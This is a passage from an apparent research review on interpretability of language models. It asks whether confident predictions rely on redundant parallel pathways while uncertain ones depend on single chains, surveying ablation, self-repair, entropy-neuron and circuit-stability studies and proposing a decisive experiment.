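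In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) isolated the effect of the researcher's choices by building one attribution graph per prompt and pruning it with nine different pairs of thresholds. The average overlap between the resulting circuits, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit, was only 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. Since each prompt's graph stayed the same, none of the disagreement came from the model. However, Parekh chose thresholds that prune in different directions, so two researchers with similar settings would probably find circuits that overlap more.

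The number of settings a connection survives seems to measure its strength more than its redundancy. Parekh therefore goes too far in suggesting that connections that survive at least half of the settings, but not all, be reported as alternative pathways. A connection can drop out at a stricter threshold because it is weak, whether or not it could replace anything. In a separate test, the connections that survived all 25 settings had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only one.

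The circuit found can depend even more on the method than on the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. Circuits that two attribution methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 when the units were whole attention heads and MLP layers. Circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Someone who ignored the method could easily conclude that a model has two routes for the same task, or that it uses the same route for different tasks.

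The size of the units also changes the picture:

| Circuits from the method with the higher overlap | Heads and MLP layers | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's circuit that recurs in at least half the examples | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by deleting a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components are stable across examples, but they aren't specific to a task. Deleting the circuit for addition damages other tasks about as much as deleting their own circuits does. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Two routes that seem different may therefore both pass through general-purpose layers that they both need, and comparing only the parts that differ would miss this shared serial step.

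Circuits of single neurons are specific to a task, but few of their neurons recur from one example to the next. This variation across prompts can't establish redundancy. A model might use one group of neurons for 36 + 59 and another for 12 + 7 because the two sums need different stored associations, and each group might be unable to compute the other sum.

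## How redundancy arises in training

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text. An optimizer repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. In ordinary training every component is present for every prediction, so a spare pathway that matters only when some component is missing never lowers the loss, and training does not directly favor it. Trained models still have spare pathways, either because some training methods do remove components or because the redundancy is a by-product of changes that lowered the loss for other reasons.

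### Dropout and layer dropping

Dropout and layer dropping, which skips whole layers at random during training, can both encourage redundancy. If an answer depends on one component that is missing 10% of the time, the answer fails 10% of the time. If either of two components can supply the answer and each is independently missing 10% of the time, it fails only 1% of the time. He and Wu deliberately used this effect to train their two-route models.

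Standard dropout usually zeroes scattered values and leaves the rest of a head's output in place, so it rewards backup heads less than this calculation suggests. Dropout also isn't necessary for self-repair, since the Hydra effect appeared in a model trained without dropout or layer dropping. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* names dropout as a possible reason why self-repair grew during fine-tuning, but doesn't test this.

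A more direct test comes from image classifiers. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained versions of ResNet-50, a residual network, with dropout strengths from 0.1 to 0.8. Dropout strength made almost no difference to how well random subsets of neurons in the last hidden layer could substitute for the whole layer.

Because the researchers trained a new classifier on each subset, that result shows only whether the remaining neurons contain enough information, not whether the original network would still give the right answer without the removed ones. Dropout could have made the original output layer more tolerant of missing neurons without affecting this measure.

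### Layers that refine the same prediction

Another explanation is iterative inference, the idea that successive layers each make a small improvement to a prediction already present in the residual stream. If $h$ is the stream and $f(h)$ is what a layer adds, the loss changes by approximately

$$L(h+f(h))-L(h)\approx f(h)\cdot\nabla L(h)$$

A small addition therefore lowers the loss if it points against the gradient, and many layers can do this for the same token.

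Suppose the right answer should have a logit margin of 8, and each of four layers closes half the remaining gap. The margin rises to 4, 6, 7 and then 7.5. If the second layer is removed, the third starts from 4 instead of 6, so it adds 2 instead of 1, and the fourth brings the margin to 7. The final margin falls by only 0.5, although the second layer had added 2, because the later layers make up the other 1.5. This requires no training with layers missing, since each layer still closes half of whatever gap remains.

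The example makes the strong assumption that every layer has the information to close the gap. Lad and colleagues' results fit this picture, since predictions grow steadily more certain in the second half of the model and swapping neighbouring middle layers does little harm. The paths Hochman and colleagues found fit it less well, because recalling a fact took several layers that each built on the one before. Both sets of results describe models after training, so they can't show that iterative refinement produced the redundancy.

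### Several heads learning one function

Several components may also learn the same function simply because each one lowers the loss. Take a choice between two tokens, where the correct one has margin $m$ and probability $p$. The loss and its slope are

$$L=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \frac{dL}{dm}=-(1-p)$$

If the margin is a sum of contributions from several heads, this slope is the same for each contribution. Training therefore tends to increase all of them at once while the answer is still uncertain.

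If four heads start at zero and learn at the same rate, each contributes 1.5 logits by the time the margin reaches 6. The model would then give the same answer even with any three of them removed. Four heads also reach that margin four times as fast as one head would.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, trained without dropout. Each input showed two labeled handwritten characters, then a third of the same kind as one of them, and the model had to give the matching label. Labels were random in every sequence, so the model could succeed only by copying from the input, as induction heads do.

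The trained model was 99.99% accurate, and all eight heads in its second layer behaved at least partly like induction heads. Removing any one except the strongest had almost no effect. Removing the strongest left accuracy at about 98%, and so did removing the other seven together. Those seven could therefore replace the strongest. Singh and colleagues call the heads additive, which is compatible with this OR pattern in accuracy.

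They then retrained the model from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active throughout. Each of the eight heads could learn the task alone to the same near-perfect level, but more slowly than the full set. On this account, the trained model has redundant heads because having several sped up learning, even though one was enough to solve the task.

Unlike in the simple calculation, the heads did not learn equally. The head that learned fastest when trained alone also became the strongest in the full model. But the second head to emerge in the full model was the third slowest when trained alone, which suggests that heads influence one another's learning.

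The first layer was redundant too. It had three previous-token heads, and each alone was enough to raise at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. The model therefore had a two-step chain with several heads at each step and many-to-many connections between the steps.

Larger models also spread induction over many heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating a model's five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of its improvement on repeated text, depending on the model. In four models, the losses from ablating these heads and the rest of a larger group separately added up to well over the loss from ablating the whole group. This negative interaction suggests that the two parts depended on each other more than they could replace each other, although the paper describes them as overlapping heavily.

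Duplicate heads can also do harm. In the mathematical model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, redundant heads add persistent random variation to the output unless the attention normalization suppresses them. The same paper notes that in a different task, in-context regression, redundant components eventually do no harm. Whether training creates pressure to eliminate duplicates therefore depends on the task and the architecture.

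### Width, data and objective

Redundancy may also come from having more neurons than the task requires. The standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer. Nanda and colleagues found that a new classifier trained on a random 10% of them kept at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. Keeping that much accuracy on a dataset with 102 kinds of flower required 80% of the neurons. When they retrained the network with only eight neurons in its last hidden layer, classifiers needed over 90% of the layer on every dataset they tried.

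Redundancy by this measure also depended on the training data and objective. It was higher in image transformers trained on the larger of two datasets and in networks trained on images altered to mislead them.

Redundancy arises partly because activity in a wide layer varies mainly along a limited number of directions. In experiments on image models, a random subset of more than about 20% of a layer's neurons performed roughly as well as the same number of directions chosen to capture the most variation, so many different subsets contained nearly the same information. This makes it plausible that wider language models also have more redundancy, but the experiments examined only how information is spread within a layer and did not compare complete pathways.

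### What "well-learned" could mean

The conjecture is that parallel pathways protect well-learned predictions. A prediction could count as well-learned because its pattern is frequent in the training data, because the model has trained for a long time since first getting it right, or because the model gets it right reliably on new inputs. A prediction can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, a model may memorise a frequent slogan without learning anything general, and it may still predict a rare fact with low confidence at the end of training.

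Bayat Makou and colleagues studied token frequency by comparing rare and common tokens. They asked whether the model copied both by the same mechanism, not whether common tokens had more redundant pathways. Researchers have looked more closely at training time, with mixed results.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. Attention heads changed roles while performance stayed steady. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 promoted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function near the end of training, just as head 11.0 began to show more of it.

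The algorithm for the John-and-Mary task nonetheless stayed the same. At checkpoints throughout training, Tigges and colleagues measured the effect of the expected type of head on each step of the circuit, as a share of the effect of all heads that could influence that step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles.

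Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may have kept performance steady, but they did not test this. A head that takes over during training may not have been a backup beforehand. If one head weakens and the loss rises, the optimizer can strengthen another that could not have replaced it earlier. Testing for a backup would require ablating the first head at a checkpoint before the change. Redundancy could also help explain why heads change roles, since a head that others can replace can lose its function without raising the loss much.

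*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes a similar change in a 14-million-parameter model. Earlier in training, ablating one head impaired the model's ability to distinguish word senses, while later in training, ablating a different head impaired it. In a 410-million-parameter model, ablating the relevant heads had only a small effect.

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) measures redundancy more directly, by removing attention heads from Pythia models and testing whether they can still copy. Soon after the smallest model learned to copy, it needed both a previous-token head and an induction head to do so. At the final checkpoints of the 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter models, accuracy stayed at 95% whichever single head Dong removed. The smallest group of heads whose removal destroyed copying had one or two heads in small or early models and three in large or late ones. That fits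 the conjecture if "well-learned" means late in training, but the comparison mixes training time with model size.

Dong also argues that newly formed circuits generally work only if all their parts are present. In 32 cases covering several abilities, removing one necessary head left a median of 17% of the ability. But the sample included only cases with at least two heads that were each necessary. This excluded fully redundant circuits, which have no such heads and would have been the strongest evidence against the claim.

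In another small transformer, heads became more necessary with training. *Marginals Before Conditionals*, a 2026 paper, zeroed each of the model's 16 heads before and after a sudden improvement on its task. Before the improvement, no removal raised the loss by as much as 0.02 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Afterwards, removing any of the four first-layer heads raised it by 3.1 to 3.7 nats. The heads probably mattered little at first because they had not yet learned to do much, so a small rise in loss when a head is removed early in training is poor evidence of redundancy. According to the paper, zeroing the heads may have distorted these figures.

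*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) includes the joint ablation needed to tell idle heads from redundant ones. In a fully trained model, zeroing each of four heads separately lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, a sum of 37. Zeroing all four together lowered it by 69 points. Repeating both kinds of ablation on one model throughout training would show whether redundancy grows over time.

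*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through training, but measured the share of components that recurred in circuits for different examples rather than redundancy. This share peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. The decline could mean that the model developed more varied routes, but not necessarily redundant ones. The effects of removing the circuits were also hard to interpret, because the model performed near chance for most of training.

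### Reliable generalization and circuit stability

If "well-learned" is defined by performance on new inputs, it leads to a different measurement. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asks whether a model uses the same circuit for different versions of a task. Sun scores each connection by how much ablating it changes performance, then ranks the connections separately for each version. Stability is the average correlation between these rankings.

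In Gemma-2-2B, the circuits for addition fell into about five groups according to the lengths of the two numbers. The model was right 70% of the time when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but only 47% of the time when the order was reversed. A model that had fully learned addition would treat both orders as the same problem. Sun also found that prompting two larger models to reason step by step raised both their accuracy and their circuit stability on questions about sports. These case studies link stability to generalization, but they don't show that stability causes it.

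Stability also differs from redundancy. A model that uses the same serial chain on every addition problem is stable but has no backup. Sun's scores come from ablating one connection at a time, so two fully redundant connections would both score near zero. Small differences between these near-zero scores could then change the rankings and make a redundant model look unstable.

Sun would prefer a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms, because duplicates make a model longer to describe, and in learning theory longer descriptions give weaker guarantees of generalization. This preference rests on theory rather than measurement, but it conflicts with the assumption that reliable predictions should have more parallel pathways.

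### Why the pressure fades

The derivation for two tokens also implies a limit on how much redundancy a confident prediction can gain from its own training. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct logit is $-(1-p)$ for a vocabulary of any size. With two candidate tokens, a margin of 1 gives $p=0.731$ and a margin of 6 gives $p=0.9975$. The ratio of the two slopes is

$$\frac{1-0.731}{1-0.9975}\approx109$$

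The gradient on the correct logit is about 109 times smaller for the confident prediction than for the less confident one (using unrounded probabilities). Another pathway to the same answer would lower the loss very little, so training puts little pressure on the model to develop one.

Frequency can offset this. A pattern predicted at the higher probability receives about as much total gradient as one predicted at the lower probability if it occurs 109 times as often. Common optimizers also rescale their steps according to the recent size of the gradients, so learning need not slow by a factor of 109. But a confident prediction still contributes little to the direction of a step when the same batch contains many uncertain ones.

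The ratio also overstates the difference if the uncertainty comes from the text itself. Suppose a token follows a given context 73.1% of the time, and the model gives it that probability. The push to raise its logit when it appears then cancels, on average, the push to lower it when another token appears. Training therefore creates no more pressure to add pathways for this prediction than for the confident one. The comparison applies to uncertain predictions that the model could still improve.

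Redundant support for a confident prediction must therefore arise mostly before the prediction becomes confident, or through training on other text that uses the same components. For example, an induction head that improves on difficult repetitions can also become a redundant pathway for easy ones.

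## Whether confident predictions are more redundant than uncertain ones

No published paper appears to propose that parallel pathways protect confident predictions while uncertain ones depend on a single chain, or to compare redundancy between the two kinds of prediction. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other aims, such as stopping a model from reciting its training data.

### What the conjecture predicts

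The best argument that confident predictions are more redundant starts with training, which can strengthen several components at once while an answer is still uncertain. By the time the prediction is confident, the model may have more support for it than it needs. A larger logit margin can also require more components. If no component can add more than 2 logits, a margin of 8 needs at least four, while a margin of 1 can come from just one.

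The arithmetic supports only a weak version of the conjecture. A model with more components contributing to its answer can lose more of them before the answer changes, but this follows from the wide margin alone. In the stronger version, other pathways compensate for a deleted one and so preserve the margin. If that is true, then as confidence rises, deleting one component should reduce the margin by fewer logits, and the interaction between two components (the drop in margin from deleting both minus the sum of the drops from deleting each separately) should become more positive.

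Single losses are hard to interpret alone, since a large one may only mean that a confident prediction had more margin to lose. The interaction also grows with the size of the contributions, so it helps to divide it by the joint loss:

$$\rho=\frac{L_{AB}-L_A-L_B}{L_{AB}}$$

This ratio, $\rho$, is +1 for a perfect OR arrangement, 0 for an adder and −1 for a perfect AND. Doubling every contribution leaves it unchanged. If the conjecture is right, $\rho$ should be near +1 for confident predictions and near −1 for uncertain ones. The conjecture would be only half right if $\rho$ were 0.8 for confident predictions and 0.4 for uncertain ones. Confident predictions would then be more redundant, but uncertain ones would not depend on a single chain.

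The way a transformer adds up logits doesn't determine whether confident predictions are more or less redundant than uncertain ones. With two candidate tokens, if a single component supplies a margin of 6 logits, the model is 99.8% confident, but its prediction depends entirely on that component. If two interchangeable heads instead supply 4 logits to one token and another interchangeable pair supplies 3.5 to the other, the margin is only 0.5 logits and the probability is 62%. Yet deleting any one of the four heads changes nothing, because the remaining head in its pair still supplies the full amount.

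### How a wide margin can pass for redundancy

Counting the answers that survive an ablation makes confident predictions look better protected even without any redundancy, because an ablation that lowers the margin by 2 logits changes an answer with a margin of 1 but not one with a margin of 6.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that take both images and text, in cases where the image conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 attention heads promote the learned answer. Among the cases where deleting all 21 changed the answer, deleting any single head left it unchanged in 85.5%. The paper counts these cases as redundancy, but it also reports that single deletions lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Heads whose contributions simply add together would produce the same pattern.

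Measuring in probabilities creates a different illusion. Suppose two heads supply the whole margin between two candidate tokens, and neither responds to the loss of the other:

| | 3 logits each | 0.5 logits each |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, intact | 99.8% | 73.1% |
| Probability without one head | 95.3% | 62.2% |
| Probability without either | 50% | 50% |
| Joint loss ÷ summed single losses, in probability | 5.5 | 1.06 |
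| The same ratio, in training loss | 7.5 | 1.18 |
| The same ratio, in logits | 1 | 1 |

Both pairs are adders, but when their effects are measured in probabilities, the confident prediction looks strongly redundant and the uncertain one barely does. Deleting one member of the pair behind a confident prediction hardly changes its probability, because the softmax curve is flat near the top. Deleting the second member then lowers the probability sharply, because the prediction has reached the steep part of the curve. Measuring with the training loss, as many researchers do on ordinary text, exaggerates the difference further.

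### How normalization sets confidence

A model can also be more or less confident with the same support for its answer, because the final normalization divides every logit by the size of the residual stream. Suppose the components contribute 60 units to the margin before this division. Dividing by 10 gives a margin of 6 and, again with two candidates, a probability of 99.8%. Dividing by 30 gives a margin of 2 and a probability of 88%.

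Some neurons seem to specialise in changing that divisor. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) examines "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over tokens, and is high when the model is unsure. These neurons have large output weights but write almost entirely along directions that barely affect any logit. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. An active entropy neuron therefore makes the residual stream vector longer without favouring any token, and the normalization pulls all the logits closer together.

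To confirm that entropy neurons act through the normalization, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, first letting the normalization respond and then holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the effect on the loss was about the same either way. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the normalization fixed. They found similar neurons in five model families. In Llama 2 7B, ablating these neurons changed the entropy of the predictions considerably but seldom changed the top token.

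Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium to remove the normalization and found that its three main entropy neurons then had no effect on the loss. The model also became more confident, and its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. They suspect that disabling these neurons explains only part of the change, and fine-tuning also altered the other weights. Still, both studies are evidence against using confidence to measure how many pathways support an answer.

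Entropy neurons can also make self-repair look stronger on confident predictions. Suppose the final stream has a length of 10 in the direction that favours the answer and 10 in other directions, and a deletion removes 1 unit from the favourable direction. The stream shrinks, so the divisor falls, and rescaling restores 46% of the lost contribution. If entropy neurons add a length of 20 in an unrelated direction, the prediction becomes less confident. The same deletion then changes the total length less, so rescaling restores only 15%. An experimenter would measure about three times as much self-repair on the confident prediction, even though the pathways behind both predictions are identical.

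Induction heads, which continue repeated text, may produce this kind of repair more directly. Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons lower the model's confidence on repeated sequences, apparently as a hedge in case the repetition stops. *INTRYGUE* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty when models answer from supplied documents, reports that mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads reduced the activity of these neurons, and that ablating 30 entropy neurons made the model's answers less uncertain. Deleting induction heads would then remove both support for the repeated token and some of the residual stream's length, which was shrinking the token's logit. The remaining logits would grow even though no other pathway had supplied the token.

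### Pruning heads on memorised text

An experiment on memorisation comes closest to comparing predictions by confidence. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) gave models the first 16, 32 or 50 tokens of passages from their training data. They counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced the same number of following tokens exactly. They then trained an on–off gate for each head, with the model's weights frozen, to find heads the models did not need on Wikipedia text. This removed 396 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B and 729 of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL.

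The pruned models predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than before, but they reproduced far fewer memorised passages. With 32-token prompts, GPT-2 XL went from 5,540 passages to 473. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also measured the average gap between the two highest logits:

| | Before pruning | After pruning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, memorised | 8.79 | 3.60 | −5.19 |
| Pythia-2.8B, other text | 2.01 | 1.86 | −0.15 |
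| GPT-2 XL, memorised | 7.68 | 3.86 | −3.82 |
| GPT-2 XL, other text | 2.02 | 1.76 | −0.26 |

This result is compatible with the conjecture, even though the confident predictions lost far more logits. If a pathway is redundant, single deletions should cause small losses and joint deletions large ones, and this experiment made only joint deletions. Hundreds of deletions could easily remove both a pathway and its backups.

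The gap between the two highest logits is also a poor measure of damage to an uncertain prediction, because it can never be negative. If the logit for "cat" is 2 higher than the logit for "dog" before the damage and 2 lower afterwards, the gap is 2 both times, even though the model's answer has changed.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's result for memorised text is hard to interpret because they averaged the gap over the text the model generated. Once a pruned model departs from a memorised passage, it produces ordinary text with ordinary gaps. If Pythia-2.8B had kept its original gap of 8.79 at a quarter of the positions and had the ordinary gap of 1.86 at the rest, the average would be about 3.6, as observed. This mixture is realistic, since the pruned model still completed between 14% and 24% of the passages. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that narrower gaps made the model leave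 the memorised passages, but leaving them would also have narrowed the average gap.

The choice of heads also biases the comparison. The gates closed only on heads the model could spare on ordinary text, which protects ordinary predictions by design. Removing the same number of heads at random also suppressed memorised passages, but it badly damaged GPT-2 XL's ordinary predictions, raising perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.08 to 146.82. The table has no matching figures for random removal. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also acknowledge that they did not match the two kinds of text for predictability.

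One of their findings favours the conjecture. In the intact models, heads put over 95% of their attention on a single position more often on memorised text than on other text, 1.4 times as often in Pythia-2.8B and 1.76 times as often in GPT-2 XL. More of these heads also attended to the same position, so several may have been copying the same information in parallel. However, some of that overlap would arise because more heads were sharply focused. Two heads can also read different information from the same position, in which case neither could replace the other.

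### Whether answers and confidence share components

The number of pathways to a model's answer might have little to do with its confidence if the model works out the two in different places. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this separation exists in eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's last layer, to predict the share of correct answers. They used the probe's output as the measure of confidence. This measure differs from the probability of the next token, which can be low just because the model could phrase the same answer in several ways.

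Zeroing one attention or MLP layer at a time showed that layers that mattered for accuracy tended to matter for the probe as well. The match was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but changes in the probe typically explained only about a third of the variance in accuracy (median $R^2$ of 0.33).

The conjecture depends on some link of this kind, but the link doesn't show how many pathways there are, because a single chain that produced both the answer and the confidence would give the same result. Teplica and colleagues warn that causal tracing, their other main method, can miss information that travels along several parallel paths.

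Another of their experiments comes closer to testing redundancy. In each of 2,000 trials, they removed a random subset of the layers' attention and MLP blocks, each with a 20% chance of removal, and fitted a linear regression to the results. The regression cannot detect redundancy because it gives each block the same effect regardless of which others are missing. Adding a term for each pair of blocks could reveal it. Gemma 2 2B has 52 blocks and therefore 1,326 pairs, and each pair would be missing together in about 80 trials. Splitting the questions by the probe's output would then give a rough comparison by confidence, though the regression would have to use logits instead of accuracy, since an answer with a wide margin can stay correct even when the removals weaken it.

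Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied confidence that a model states in words. They asked two 3-billion-parameter models factual questions, then asked for a confidence score from 0 to 99 for each answer. For their circuit analysis, they chose wrong answers whose scores were high but fell sharply when the correct answer replaced the wrong one in the prompt. They then subtracted the average logit of six low scores from that of six high scores. In Qwen2.5-3B, on one set of questions, the difference was 10.05 logits.

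Zhao and colleagues took the ten components that seemed most responsible and replaced their outputs with those from the prompt containing the correct answer. The losses from replacing each component separately added up to about 20.3 logits, but replacing all ten together produced a loss of only 8.5. Redundancy would produce the opposite pattern. In a strict chain of ten, where each step carries the whole signal, the sum would be ten times the joint loss. Here it was 2.4 times, so the components probably form partial chains that share steps. A joint loss smaller than the sum can still hide pairs that back each other up.

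They also deleted the 3,000 most important connections from each model, which removed 74% to 79% of the gap. They take this as evidence against substantial backup pathways. It does show that nothing outside the circuit could make up most of the loss, but the deletion would also have removed any parallel pathways inside it.

This evidence concerns the confidence a model states, which is different from how confident its predictions are. A model can state "90" while giving the token "90" a modest probability, and the answer it is rating may have been a guess. Even so, a gap of 10 logits between high and low scores is itself a strong preference. It seems to depend on components that rely on one another, which would be unexpected if strong preferences generally had parallel support.

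### The predictions that researchers leave out

The main self-repair studies used facts the model got right and tokens to which a head contributed strongly. Later work often makes similar choices. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) restricts its patching to answers with high stated confidence, because a low score has little room to fall. Teplica and colleagues excluded questions from their causal tracing if the model gave the correct first token a probability of 5% or less. These rules are sensible because an experimenter needs an effect large enough to measure, but as a result researchers have barely tested uncertain predictions.

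Selecting by contribution can also make the few uncertain predictions that remain unrepresentative. An uncertain prediction enters Rushing and Nanda's main sample only if one head strongly supports the answer and the model is still unsure, perhaps because other components oppose it. A prediction with weak support from many heads would not qualify. Uncertain predictions in the sample will therefore tend to look as if they depend on one component, even if uncertain predictions in general do not.

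Tracking the correct token is also a problem when the model's top prediction is wrong, because repair of the correct token's logit then makes the top prediction less secure. An experiment on uncertain predictions would have to track the token the model favours.

### Counterexamples

Some predictions seem to have a critical component and no obvious substitute. In PaliGemma 3B, another of the models in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, one attention head accounts for 60.3% of the effect of all the heads that promote the learned answer. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct search for backups, in which the researchers removed a circuit for distinguishing animate from inanimate things and searched the rest of the model. They found no strong, compact backup circuit, although they note that the search could have missed a large or diffuse one. Neither result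 is broken down by confidence, so they don't show whether confident predictions are more redundant than uncertain ones.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that GPT-2 controls subject–verb agreement through a single direction in its internal state. Reversing that direction turns singular into plural and vice versa. Many heads and neurons can write along it, so deleting one of them may do little harm even though agreement depends on a single direction.

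An informal experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small open model, shows that a simple preference can look like a backup pathway. The prompt lists four fruits, ending with mango, then counts off three of them and leaves the model to supply the fourth. When the missing fruit is mango, the logit for "Mango" is 9.35 higher than the logit for "Orange". Zeroing all 16 attention heads in layer 12 leaves 92.6% of that margin. But when the missing fruit is orange, inserting the layer's attention output from the mango prompt moves the result 79.9% of the way back to "Mango". The experimenter concluded that the layer is redundant on the clean prompt but necessary to rescue a corrupted one.

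The "corrupted" prompt is an ordinary question whose right answer is "Orange". The model favours that answer by 10.72 logits, slightly more than it favoured "Mango" on the other prompt, and zeroing layer 12's attention removes the whole margin. The model then favours "Mango" by 0.1 logits on this prompt, compared with about 8.7 on the prompt where "Mango" is right. Other components still distinguish the two prompts, but the difference between the results is only 43% of what it was. The rest of the apparent backup may be a general lean towards "Mango", perhaps because it comes last in the list. The prediction with the wider margin was therefore the one that needed layer 12. A single pair of prompts proves little, but it shows why a test needs prompts with different right answers.

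Some uncertain predictions also have redundant support. In the John-and-Mary task, GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. But with the name movers and the eight backups as the two components, the losses in *Conditional Co-Ablation* give $\rho=0.72/1.30$, or about 0.55, which is well on the redundant side. However, the model's uncertainty is partly about whether a name comes next at all, and the margin between the two names is fairly wide.

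A prediction can also survive the deletion of components because it never depended much on the context. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in Pythia-410M that raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. The less confident the model was, the closer its output came to general word frequencies. If a model gives "the" a probability of 15% mainly because the word is common, deleting the heads that read the context may leave "the" as the top prediction. An uncertain prediction like this would be hard to change because it relies on word frequencies rather than on an easily broken chain of components.

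### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive experiment has to vary confidence while keeping the task, the components and the measurements comparable. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose several tasks in which many prompts share one form, such as naming the capitals of well-known and obscure countries. Include prompts the model gets wrong. Analyse separately the prompts where the model is unsure because it has learned little and those where several answers are reasonable.
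2. Sort the prompts into bins by the probability of the top token, from about 20% to above 95%. Take that probability from a paraphrase of each prompt. With $m_0$ as the intact margin, the interaction equals $m_A+m_B-m_{AB}-m_0$, so sorting by the same run's margin would tend to push the interaction down in the confident bins.
3. Select components on separate prompts, using the same rule in every bin. The rule should include heads that become important only after others are gone, because single deletions can miss them.
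4. Delete each component, each pair and some larger groups. Check that the replacement values remove a similar share of the signal in every bin, since Ahmad and colleagues showed that one ablation method can have very different strengths on different prompts.
5. Measure the margin between the two tokens that ranked highest in the intact run, and keep the same two tokens throughout. Hold every normalization at its intact value. The divisor then cancels out of $\rho$ for each prompt, so entropy neurons cannot bias it. Repeat with the final normalization free to see how much rescaling adds.
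6. Repeat the deletions with random sets of components matched for depth and for the damage each does when deleted alone.

To avoid dividing by very small numbers, one would average the interactions and the joint losses over each bin before calculating $\rho$. The possible results would mean different things:

| Result as confidence rises | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| $\rho$ rises well above its value for the random sets, and each pathway supports the answer more when the other is missing | Confident predictions are more redundant |
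| More answers survive, but $\rho$ stays the same | The wider margin explains the survival |
| Self-repair rises only when the final normalization is free | Rescaling explains the repair |
| Self-repair rises, but deleting the compensating components as well does no further harm | The deletion released opposition, and no backup took over |
| $\rho$ falls | Confident predictions depend more on chains, contrary to the conjecture |

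The claim about uncertain predictions needs a separate test. Supporting it would require a clearly negative $\rho$ in the lowest-confidence bins, and then a patching experiment showing that one component passes information to the next. The patching experiment is needed because two parallel heads that both have to be active would also give a negative $\rho$.

The experiment is feasible on a small model. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 1 logit across prompts, detecting a difference of 0.1 logits between two bins would take about 1,600 prompts per bin, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. With ten components, each prompt requires 56 runs: one with the model intact, ten with one component deleted and 45 with two deleted. Five bins would take about 450,000 runs for one task, not counting the larger groups and random controls.

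A first test could use the John-and-Mary circuit and its known backup heads. It would take four runs per prompt: one intact, one without the name movers, one without the backups, and one without either. A higher $\rho$ on prompts where the model is more confident would be the first direct evidence for the conjecture, though only for one task in one small model.
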